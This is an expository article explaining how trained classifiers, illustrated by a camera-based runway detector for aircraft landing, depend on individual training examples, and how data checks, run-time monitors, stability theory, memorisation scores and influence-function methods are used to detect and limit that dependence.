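# How classifiers depend on particular training examples, and how checks and filters guard against it in safety-critical systems

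## What a trained classifier is, and where checks can be placed

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one of a fixed set of categories. In machine learning, the rules for this assignment come from examples instead of being written by hand. Engineers collect inputs whose correct categories they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match those categories for most of the inputs. The classifier therefore depends on which examples the engineers collected. If a few are missing or have the wrong category, the answer on some later case may change, even though the overall error rate hardly changes. Engineers guard against this with checks on the data, the model and its outputs. A check's value depends on how independent it is of the classifier and how many correct outputs it rejects along with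 the wrong ones.

### The runway case

Landing an aircraft by camera is a good example because much of the data is public. Airliners can already land themselves, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) point out in *LARD* that the equipment is expensive and reduces landings per hour, so it is used only in bad weather. In good visibility, the pilot still has to see the runway. A camera in the aircraft's nose could take over some of that work, particularly if airlines one day fly with a single pilot.

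*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design. In the first stage, a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, draws a box around the runway in the image. The second stage crops the image to that box and locates the runway's four corners. The third uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works through a similar system in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. That system produces a cockpit reading of how far the aircraft has strayed sideways or vertically from its glide path, and the pilot decides how to respond.

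The network that draws the box is an object detector, but it contains a classifier that labels each candidate box "runway" or "not runway". A mistake in that label carries through to every later stage.

The network learns from training examples, each of which is an image together with its label, the correct answer. In LARD, the label records where the runway's four corners lie in the image. Ducoffe and colleagues produced most of these labels automatically. They recorded each runway's geographic coordinates once, and a program used these and the virtual camera's position and angle to calculate where the corners fall in every synthetic image. This saves a lot of labour, but one wrong coordinate would spoil all the images of that runway, roughly 450 in the training set.

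### How training produces a decision

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which grows as the network's output moves away from the label. A common choice for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. If the box contains a runway and the network gives "runway" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The training procedure computes the average loss over a batch of examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this many thousands of times. All the examples act on the same weights, so training on an image of one runway can change the network's output for an image of another.

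EASA's example system takes images of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours. Each image is therefore a list of 786,432 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in this space where the answer changes from "runway" to "not runway". Even a training set of fourteen thousand images, about the size of LARD's, leaves almost all of this space empty. The boundary's position between the examples depends on a limited number of them, on the design of the network, and partly on chance.

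Training a network is partly random. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Training runs that use the same data but different seeds produce different networks, which often have nearly equal error rates but give different answers on some cases.

### Scores, thresholds and kinds of error

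For every candidate box, the trained network produces a score between 0 and 1. The score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the network is right. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, warn that networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. Engineers still have to use the score, so they choose a threshold, and the system reports only the boxes that score above it.

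A false positive is a report of a runway where there is none, and a false negative is a real runway that the system fails to report. An object detector also needs a rule for how closely a predicted box must match the true one to count as correct. The standard measure is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Most applications require at least 0.5, but Dario and colleagues require 0.7 because landing needs an accurate position.

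Suppose a network scores 1,000 candidate boxes, of which 100 contain a runway. It reports 120 boxes, 90 of them correctly, which leaves 30 false positives and 10 false negatives. Precision is the share of reported runways that are real, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of real runways that the system reports, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Raising the threshold removes boxes from the report, which tends to raise precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Dario and colleagues set their threshold at 0.695 as a compromise between precision and recall.

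Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines accuracy, a cruder measure, as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. Of the 1,000 boxes in the example, the program correctly reported 90 as runways and correctly ignored 870 others, so its accuracy is 96%. A program that never reported a runway would still be 90% accurate.

### Training, validation and test data

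A network can do well on its training examples by fitting their accidental details, so engineers divide their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to make choices that training does not, such as the number of layers in the network or the threshold on the score. Because they keep whatever performs best on the validation set, the error rate measured there is somewhat too low. They therefore estimate the chosen model's error rate on a separate test set, which is reliable only if it played no part in training or in choosing the model.

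A random split would scatter near-identical images, such as two views of the same runway from slightly different distances, across the training, validation and test sets. Dario and colleagues therefore split by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 others for validation. The synthetic test images in LARD come from 79 runways at 40 airports, none of which appear in the training set. In EASA's example, separate groups of people prepare the development data and the test data, and the developers cannot access the test set while they work.

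### Why average accuracy says too little

A system is safety-critical if an error in it can injure or kill someone. EASA judges that even if the landing system only displays guidance to a pilot, its failure could contribute to conditions as severe as "Hazardous", the aviation severity class just below catastrophic. If the system were connected to an autopilot, engineers would have to consider even more severe conditions.

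For such a system, average accuracy can hide consistent failure in one situation. The synthetic part of the LARD test set has about 28 images for each of its 79 runways. A detector that is right on every image of 78 runways and wrong on every image of the remaining one would have an accuracy of about 98.7%. But it would fail in every frame for an aircraft approaching that one runway, and taking more images with the same camera would not help.

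An average also gives every error the same weight. A pilot has time to notice that the guidance is blank when the detector misses a runway three miles out, but much less time to notice a mistake when it confidently draws a box around a parallel taxiway shortly before touchdown. Precision and recall separate missed runways from false detections, but they are also averages, and neither shows which runway the errors occurred on.

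### Several models, or no answer

Engineers can respond to unreliable answers by training an ensemble, which is a set of models for the same task, and combining or comparing their answers. For example, five networks trained with different random seeds might vote on each box, or the system might treat a split vote as a warning. But if all five learned from the same wrong label, they may well agree on the same wrong answer.

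The system can also abstain, meaning it withholds its answer. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to abstain: a mistake is likely, or the input is very unlike the training data. Chow's rule covers the first. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, then answering with a probability p of being right carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when 1 − p is less than c. If c is 0.1, the system answers only when p exceeds 0.9. The rule assumes that p is the true probability of being right, which an overconfident network overestimates.

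Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) pairs it with risk, the average loss on the accepted cases alone. An engineer has to trade one against the other. Suppose a network misclassifies 40 of 1,000 images, and a check rejects 100 images, including 31 of the misclassified ones. Coverage falls to 90% and the error rate on the accepted images falls from 4% to 1%, but the system also loses 69 correct answers.

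How much is lost by rejecting an output depends on the fallback, which is what the system does instead. In EASA's example, the landing system switches off its guidance and the pilot carries on without it. This seems tolerable in clear daylight with an attentive pilot. It would be much less tolerable if the aircraft relied on the camera because a lone pilot was already overloaded.

### Four places for a check

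Engineers can place checks on the training data, on the finished model before release, and on each input and output during operation. What a check can catch depends mostly on the information available at that point.

People who check training data have the images, the labels and plenty of time, and they can ask someone to look at doubtful cases. Bougacha and colleagues discarded images in which the virtual camera was below ground or inside a hillside, and others in which the runway markings had disappeared. Checkers can also find wrong labels at this stage. Missing examples are harder to find because there is nothing to inspect. The best available check is to compare the collection with the component's operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions under which it is meant to work. For the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, these conditions include clear daylight, a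 fully visible runway and an aircraft within about three nautical miles and a few degrees of the normal approach path. Finding out which later answers a suspicious label will change requires a trained model as well as the data.

Engineers can run the finished model on the held-out test set and compare its outputs with the known answers. They can also compare it with other models, or alter the images and see whether its answers change. Having known answers is a great advantage over checks in operation, where the correct answers aren't available. But a test result covers only the kinds of case in the test set. If no test image shows a runway half in the shadow of a mountain, the error rate doesn't measure how well the model handles such runways.

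Many people use "validation" both for this work before release and for accepting or rejecting single outputs once the system is running. Validation before release uses many cases with known answers to support a decision about a model. In operation, the decision is about one output, and it has to be made while the aircraft is still descending and nobody knows the right answer. The validation data set is used only before release. A component that accepts or rejects inputs or outputs in operation is called a run-time monitor, to avoid confusion.

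Dario and colleagues put two such monitors ahead of their network. One takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and compares them with the operational design domain. The other is meant to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the training set was drawn from. It measures simple properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, and rejects values that were rare or absent in the training set. Neither monitor uses anything the network computes, so a fault in the network's weights cannot directly affect them, but they also cannot detect whether the network is about to make a mistake. They may reject a foggy image that the network would have handled correctly. They will also accept an ordinary image on which the network fails, and a wrong label in the training set can cause such a failure.

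A monitor on the outputs can use more information: the image, the network's internal values, its score, its answer, and the answers on earlier frames. It can reject a low score, or a runway that jumps across the picture from one frame to the next. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation to flag predictions that do not fit the known shape of the runway. The monitor does not have the true answer, so it has to infer errors from indirect signs. It has no sign of an error when a wrong box has a plausible shape, a steady position and a high score. If the monitor relies on the network's score, the bad training example that caused the wrong answer may also have raised that score.

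## How one training example can change a classification

### A boundary on a line

Suppose a classifier assigns each number to one of two categories, A or B. The training set has A examples at 1, 2 and 4, and B examples at 8, 9 and 10. The training procedure finds the A and B examples that are closest together and puts the boundary midway between them. Those examples are at 4 and 8, so the boundary is at 6, and the classifier answers A below it and B above it.

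If the example at 4 is missing, the nearest A is at 2 and the boundary moves to 5. The classification of a new case at 5.5 then changes from A to B. If the example at 1 is missing instead, the boundary stays at 6, because its position does not depend on that example.

If the example at 4 is instead kept but mislabelled as B, the closest pair is 2 and 4, and the boundary moves to 3. This changes the answer for all cases between 3 and 6, while removing the example changed it only for those between 5 and 6. The wrong label has a larger effect because it adds a B at 4 as well as taking away an A.

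The example at 4 matters so much partly because it is next to the boundary and partly because no other A is near it. If there were a second A at 3.9, removing the one at 4 would move the boundary only to 5.95. Position, scarcity and wrong labels are separate causes, but they often occur together because annotators tend to find unusual cases harder to label.

A wrong label can also cause errors far from the boundary. If the annotator labels the example at 2 as B, no single boundary separates the categories any more. A more flexible rule, called nearest-neighbour, can still fit the data by giving each case the label of the nearest training example. On the original data, this rule also puts its boundary at 6. With the wrong label at 2, it also classifies cases between 1.5 and 3 as B. Neural networks can form isolated regions like this too.

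Neural networks are harder to analyse than points on a line, because even a distant example affects the shared weights, and some answers also depend on the random seed. The sensible way to measure an example's effect is to train the network many times with and without it, and compare the probability of an answer in the two cases.

### Algorithmic stability

Learning theorists call this kind of sensitivity algorithmic stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. Let S be a training set of m examples, A(S) the classifier that a procedure A produces from it, and S∖i the same set without example i. Let ℓ(A(S), z) be the classifier's loss on a labelled case z. The procedure has uniform stability β if

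|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every possible training set S of that size, every example i in it and every case z. So β is a ceiling on how much any one removal can change the loss on any one case. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it can change the loss by at most 2β. This covers a changed label as well.

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted to know how far the error on the training set underestimates the error on new cases. If no single example matters much, the two should be close. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

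R ≤ E + 2β + (4mβ + M) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here R is the average loss on new cases, E is the average loss on the training set, M is the largest possible loss, and δ is the chance of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. The term 2β allows for the average difference between the losses on training and new cases, and the last term allows for an unrepresentative training set.

With m = 14,000 (roughly the size of the LARD runway training set), M = 1 and δ = 0.05, a β of 1/m gives a bound on the loss on new cases of at most about 0.05 above the training loss. If β is 0.01, the added terms come to more than 5, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. In general, β has to shrink faster than 1/√m as the training set grows, according to *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability*, a set of Binghamton University lecture notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents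 a later bound by Feldman and Vondrák that multiplies β by logarithmic factors instead of √m, so β can be larger, though it still has to be small.

If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, β can only be 0 or 1, because a single changed answer anywhere, like the one at 5.5, makes it 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore looked at the classifier's raw score, whose sign determines the category. If removing one example can never move a score by more than β, then any case whose score is further than β from zero keeps its category. A safety engineer would like this kind of guarantee because it applies to a particular case. For a version of the support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose training penalises complicated boundaries, they proved that β is at most κ²/(2λm), where κ² limits the size of the inputs as the method measures them and λ is the strength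 of the penalty.

Average stability is much easier to achieve than uniform stability. For a rule that lets the k nearest of m training examples vote, Bousquet and Elisseeff note that removing one example changes the answer on a random case with probability at most k/m. With one neighbour and 14,000 examples, that is at most 1 in 14,000. But the rule has only trivial uniform stability, because a single example decides the answer in some cases.

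Large neural networks are in a similar position. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories, after replacing all the labels with random ones. One network still reached 100% accuracy on its training set but scored 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing. The same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75% on test images. The definition of uniform stability covers every possible training set, so β is the same for both runs. A β small enough to give a good bound for the true labels would also rule out the gap of about 90 points seen with random labels. So β must be large, and the bound cannot explain why the network trained on true labels does well on test images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, draws the same conclusion but leaves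 open whether a weaker definition that accounts for the data would do better.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, start from the actual training set and compute intervals that contain every value the weights could reach if someone replaced up to k of its examples. From these they derive a limit on how much the loss could change. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones that are also mathematically certain, and they work for small networks and for the last layer of large ones. The bounds become looser as layers are added, because the intervals widen. In a two-dimensional test problem, the case with the worst possible change usually lay far from any real data, which helps explain why uniform stability is so pessimistic. The final guarantee covers the average gap between training and new error, so it does not identify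 which cases are fragile.

### Why a classifier may have to memorise rare examples

Bousquet and Elisseeff observed that a stable procedure must make a significant number of errors on its own training set. Modern networks usually make almost none, even though some of the labels are bound to be wrong. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that fitting the training labels this closely is the right approach for many kinds of data.

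Feldman's argument starts from the fact that a category contains many different kinds of case. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species, some in close-up, some in foliage and some in the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Many of the rare kinds will therefore appear exactly once in a training set. Feldman calls such an example a singleton and assumes that the classifier cannot work out its label from the other examples.

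A singleton is the only training example of its kind. Some singletons come from kinds that make up about 1/n of future cases, where n is the number of training examples. Memorising one of these, which means fitting a label that the rest of the data would not predict, reduces the error rate by an amount on the order of 1/n. Other singletons come from kinds so rare that they will hardly ever occur again, and memorising them gains almost nothing. Because one example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, and memorising an example that never recurs does little harm, the best policy is to memorise every singleton.

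The same reasoning extends to wrong labels. If we add a lone A at 14 to the line, the nearest-neighbour rule classifies every case above 12 as A. The new example may be the first of a rare kind of A or a B with a wrong label, and the training set looks the same either way. As long as the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, fitting it is the better choice. But if an example has many similar neighbours, their labels show the right answer, so memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

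Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error rate:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the classifier gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ depends only on n and on how common the different kinds are. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is at least about 0.47/n. A classifier that fails to fit the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate. With ten equally common categories, the best achievable rate is about 15%.

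Other theoretical work supports this. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, constructed problems in which any sufficiently accurate procedure must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including information irrelevant to the task. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar result for some problems where only one relevant example is available. These problems are simplified, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that it is unclear how far the results apply to typical datasets. It adds that memorisation may make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

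### Testing the argument on photographs

The memorisation score makes the idea measurable. For a training example with input x and label y, Feldman defines it as

Pr[a classifier trained on S answers y for x] − Pr[a classifier trained on S∖i answers y for x]

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If networks get an image right in 98% of runs that include it and 10% of runs that leave it out, its score is 0.88. On the line, the lone A at 14 has a score of 1. The correctly labelled example at 4 has a score of 0, since the classifier would still answer A at 4 without it, even though its removal changes the answer at 5.5. The score therefore measures an example's effect on itself, and its effect on other cases needs a separate measurement.

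Calculating the scores directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated them with far fewer. They trained each network on a random 70% of the examples, then compared the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it. A few thousand runs are enough because every network contributes to the estimate for every example. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), and 2,000 on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

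About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest and comes from only five runs. On visual inspection, the high-scoring images were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples.

Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images in which training on a memorised image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 8.88% of the test images, but only 35 in MNIST, which has little variety and many examples of each digit.

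They then trained new networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. So a small number of training examples can greatly affect accuracy on certain test images while hardly affecting the rest. Some of this is due to how the images were gathered, since pairs with an effect above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

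*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) supported the theory on three text-classification tasks, where removing the most memorised examples hurt performance more than removing random ones. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) disputes what Feldman's score measures. It measures memorisation by a network's ability to predict random labels, and finds no correlation between this measure and Feldman's score on CIFAR-100. It argues that the score instead measures whether the network can classify an example correctly without having seen it. This is fair, since a network that fits all its training labels has a probability close to 1 of classifying an example correctly when that example is in the training set. But the objection is mostly about the word "memorisation". A safety engineer still needs to know whether the right answer on an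 example depends on having that example in the training set.

### A defect or the price of rare cases

A high score does not show whether an example is valuable or wrong. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains why: mislabelled examples and useful rare ones both strongly affect how the model classifies those same examples, but only the useful ones help it classify other cases. *APEX* (2026) cites evidence that the two kinds behave differently during training, so it may be possible to separate them, though not by the score alone.

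Suppose an engineer discovers that the runway detector's answer for one runway depends on a single training image. If the image's label is wrong, the dependence is a defect, and correcting the label removes it. If the label is right, the image may be the only reason the detector recognises runways of that kind. Deleting it would make the detector worse, which is a problem for any cleaning method that discards suspicious examples. It is better to collect more images of similar runways. Until then, the detector may be right about such runways, but it relies on a label that no other training image confirms.

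### Regularisation, more data and pretraining

Regularisation is a general name for changes to training that favour simpler or smoother boundaries over a perfect fit. Letting several neighbours vote has a similar effect on the line:

| Change to the training set | Boundary if the nearest example decides | Boundary if the three nearest examples vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5.5 |
| Remove the A at 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
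| Remove the A at 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Relabel the A at 4 as B | 3 | 4.5 |
| Add a lone A at 14 | 6, and A again above 12 | 5.5 |

With voting, the wrong label at 4 moves the boundary by 1 instead of 3, and removing the example moves it by 0.5 instead of 1. But voting also removes the effect of the lone A at 14, which helps if that label is wrong but hurts if the example represents a rare kind.

Ordinary regularisation is often too weak to stop neural networks from memorising training examples. Zhang and colleagues found that a network could fit about 90% of completely random labels on ImageNet with its usual regularisation switched on. Differential privacy is a much stricter method that limits how far any one training example can affect the finished model, usually to protect personal data. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN,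 a set of photographed house numbers. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) explains that atypical examples are particularly sensitive to such training because a network can recognise them only by memorising details they don't share with the rest of their category.

A network can sometimes memorise less and still become more accurate. In *What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) found that distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one, tended to both reduce memorisation and improve accuracy on new cases. Feldman's argument shows how much accuracy is lost by failing to fit singletons under his assumptions, but some of the memorisation in ordinary training seems avoidable. Design choices that engineers make for other reasons also affect memorisation.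 *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) tested a common technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the mislabelled examples had consistently high influence in networks that used the technique, and more varied influence in networks without it.

More data should reduce the dependence on single examples, since β for the support vector machine and the k/m limit for neighbour voting both shrink as the training set grows, but the benefit is uneven when the data has a long tail of rare kinds. If we repeat Feldman's Zipf calculation with 500,000 examples instead of 50,000, the share of singletons falls from 17% to about 2.4%, but their number rises from about 8,500 to about 12,000, because many kinds that were absent from the smaller set now appear once. The overall error rate improves, but the classification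 of thousands of kinds still depends on one label each. Collecting a few more examples of rare kinds would reduce this dependence more efficiently than enlarging the whole set at random, provided that someone can identify those kinds.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) found that the average memorisation score rose with the number of categories, including on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A larger training set does not necessarily make wrong labels harder to learn. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on images with randomised labels or pixels, and found that as the dataset grew, a network could memorise each example after seeing it fewer times. They did not test ordinary data with a few wrong labels, where similar images with correct labels might counteract the errors.

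Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection before adapting it to a particular task, often by training only the last layer. This should reduce the effect of single examples in the second stage, because they can change fewer weights. A result from Feldman and Zhang seems to confirm this. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on 4,000 random subsets. Only 38 examples had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time.

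But the frozen layers had already learned from all the examples, including those missing from each subset. The retrained last layers reached 75.8% test accuracy, against 72.3% for whole networks trained on subsets of the same size, which suggests that the frozen layers still carried information from the missing examples. The experiment therefore shows that most memorisation happens before the last layer, but it doesn't measure the benefit of pretraining. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker come closer to measuring it, since they computed their bounds for last layers trained on top of existing image and language models. They treat the pretrained model as fixed, so their bounds cover only changes to the examples used to train the last layer. A proper test would pretrain a network on separate data and compare its scores with those of a network trained from scratch.

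The pretraining collection also has wrong labels. *Captured by Captions* (2025) examined CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and often serves as a starting point for image classifiers. When its training set included some images with the wrong captions, those images averaged 0.586 on a memorisation measure designed for CLIP, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned images. An engineer who trains only a last layer on top of such a model can inspect every label used to train that layer and still inherit errors from the pretraining collection, which may contain millions of images the engineer has never seen.

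## Finding the training examples a prediction depends on

A few training examples can decide a classifier's answer, but an engineer still has to find out which ones. Suppose a runway detector works at every test airport except one, where it labels a parallel taxiway as the runway. Some of its 14,000 training images may have contributed to this mistake because they were mislabelled or showed an unusual view, and the engineer wants a short list of images to inspect. Researchers call the problem of finding such examples training data attribution.

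### Retraining without one example

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The engineer removes one example, retrains the network on the rest, and measures how much the output on a given case changes. This change is the example's influence on that case. Repeating this for every example lets the engineer rank them by influence.

Retraining without each example in turn is impractical because it requires so many training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used heavily optimised code that trains a small network on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds. Even at that speed, leaving out each of the 50,000 training images once would take nearly ten days on one graphics processor. One run per image isn't enough, because the random seed also affects the output. With 100 runs per image, this would take more than two and a half years, and a runway detector takes much longer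 to train than this small network.

Leave-one-out retraining also misses examples that can substitute for each other. Suppose the line of A and B examples has a second A at 3.9. Removing the A at 4 moves the boundary by only 0.05, and removing the one at 3.9 doesn't move it at all, so both look unimportant. But removing both moves it by 1. To catch such cases by retraining, the engineer would have to remove each pair of examples in turn, and 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs.

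### The influence function

An engineer can use the influence function to estimate how removing one training example would change a trained network, without retraining it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) traces the method to statistical work of the 1970s, which Koh and Liang revived for machine learning in 2017. The method calculates how the trained weights would shift if the example counted slightly less in the average loss, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the shift from removing it entirely.

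The calculation uses the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network. Each slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian is a square table that records how fast each slope changes as each weight changes, so it describes how sharply the loss curves.

Let θ be the weights, L(θ) the average loss over n training examples, and ℓᵢ(θ) the loss on example i. Now add a small multiple ε of ℓᵢ to the average loss. If training ends at a minimum, where the slope is zero, the new weights have to satisfy

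∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. At the old weights the first term is zero and the second is not, so the weights have to shift by some amount Δθ to restore the balance. A shift of Δθ changes the gradient of L by about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian. This has to cancel ε∇ℓᵢ, so Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a required change in slope into the shift of the weights that produces it. Each example contributes 1/n of the average loss, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n, and

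Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

The loss on a new case z then changes by about (1/n) ∇ℓ_z · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. If this change is positive, removing example i would raise the loss on z, so the example was helping.

We can check this on the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is a model with a single weight, θ. Let the loss on each number x be half of (θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. The gradient for each number is θ − x, which is 4 − 10 = −6 for the number 10. The Hessian is 1 because the gradient rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The estimated change in the mean from removing the 10 is therefore ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

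The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples even though one has been removed. In this model, when k of the n examples are removed, the true change is n/(n − k) times the estimate. The difference is negligible for one image out of 14,000 but not for a large group. Removing both 3 and 10 changes the mean by −2.5, while the separate estimates add up to only −1.25.

Most practical methods still score a group by adding up the scores of its members. Tailor and colleagues explain that this ignores interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates several times over. It can also underestimate a group's effect, as with the pair at 3.9 and 4, where the separate effects add up to 0.05 and the joint effect is 1. Tailor and colleagues instead measure how much more uncertain a model would be about the case if a whole group were withheld, and they choose the group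 one example at a time, taking into account those already chosen. Once the network is trained, the score depends on the images and not on their labels, so a safety engineer can't use it to detect wrong labels directly.

The Hessian's size is another obstacle, since a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual shortcuts: building an approximate Hessian from the training examples' gradients, and compressing each gradient into far fewer numbers by combining its entries at random. In one test, an earlier method of this kind took 211 seconds to score 233,000 training examples against 1,000 cases, and spent 96% of that time loading stored gradients. Li and colleagues compressed the gradients further and reduced the time to 7 seconds. They also applied their method to a language model with 70 billion weights and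 3.8 million training examples.

### Why the estimate fails for deep networks

The derivation is sound for models with a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped and has a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and influence functions have poorly predicted the effect of retraining such networks. To find out why, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined five assumptions behind the method in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023).

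The formula can still be used when the loss is not convex. A small change in an example's importance provably leaves a stationary point of the loss close to the original one, and the formula leads to it as long as the Hessian has an inverse. In practice, the loss is almost flat in many directions, which makes the inverse unreliable, but restricting the calculation to the strongly curved directions largely solves this.

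More seriously, retraining may not arrive at the nearby point. Training takes thousands of steps, and a small change in the loss alters the first step slightly, so every later step starts from a slightly different place. Schioppa and colleagues derived an upper limit on the gap between the weights trained with and without the change, and this limit grows exponentially with the total length of the steps. They then continued training BERT, a language model, and a ResNet, a common type of image network, with extra importance given to 16 examples. The gap grew exponentially in both networks.

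They also measured how long the estimates stay useful. Starting from a partly trained network, they reduced the importance of one training example at a time, continued training, and compared the changes in loss on 16 test cases with the predicted changes. They kept the order of the examples and all other random choices the same. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high and declined steadily. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of brief further training, but not of retraining from scratch.

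Even so, the examples the method picks out do have some effect. When either network misclassified a case, Schioppa and colleagues took 50 influential examples, changed their labels to the right answer for that case, and trained the network for up to 50 more steps. On BERT this corrected many more mistakes than relabelling random examples did, but on CIFAR-10 the success rate was only about 2% higher. Most of the original labels were correct, so the repair worked by teaching the networks wrong labels, which would make it a poor way to fix a runway detector.

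### Differentiating through the whole training run

No method can use the training data alone to predict a difference caused by the random seed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and all other sources of randomness, and predicts what this one training run would have produced from slightly different data. It calculates each example's effect through every step of training instead of relying on the Hessian at the end.

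A training run with two steps shows how this works. The model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards one example. Step 1 uses the number 10 and moves θ from 0 to 5. Step 2 uses the number 1 and moves θ from 5 to 3. To find the influence of the 10, we work backwards. Step 2 halves any earlier difference in θ, and step 1 added 5, so the 10 contributes 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the final value. Removing it should give 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. This is correct, because without step 1, step 2 moves θ from 0 to 0.5.

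An older method called TracIn adds up the direct effects of the steps and would give 5 as the contribution of the 10. Schioppa and colleagues criticised it for leaving out how later steps depend on earlier ones.

For a real network, the program works backwards through thousands of training steps. At each step, it starts with the sensitivity of the final output to the weights after that step. It combines this with each example's effect on the step to get that example's contribution, then calculates the sensitivity to the weights before the step. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the program stores some and recalculates the others.

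To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the CIFAR-10 training images, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the actual losses on test images with the predicted ones. The average rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means the actual and predicted losses are in the same order. Existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97.

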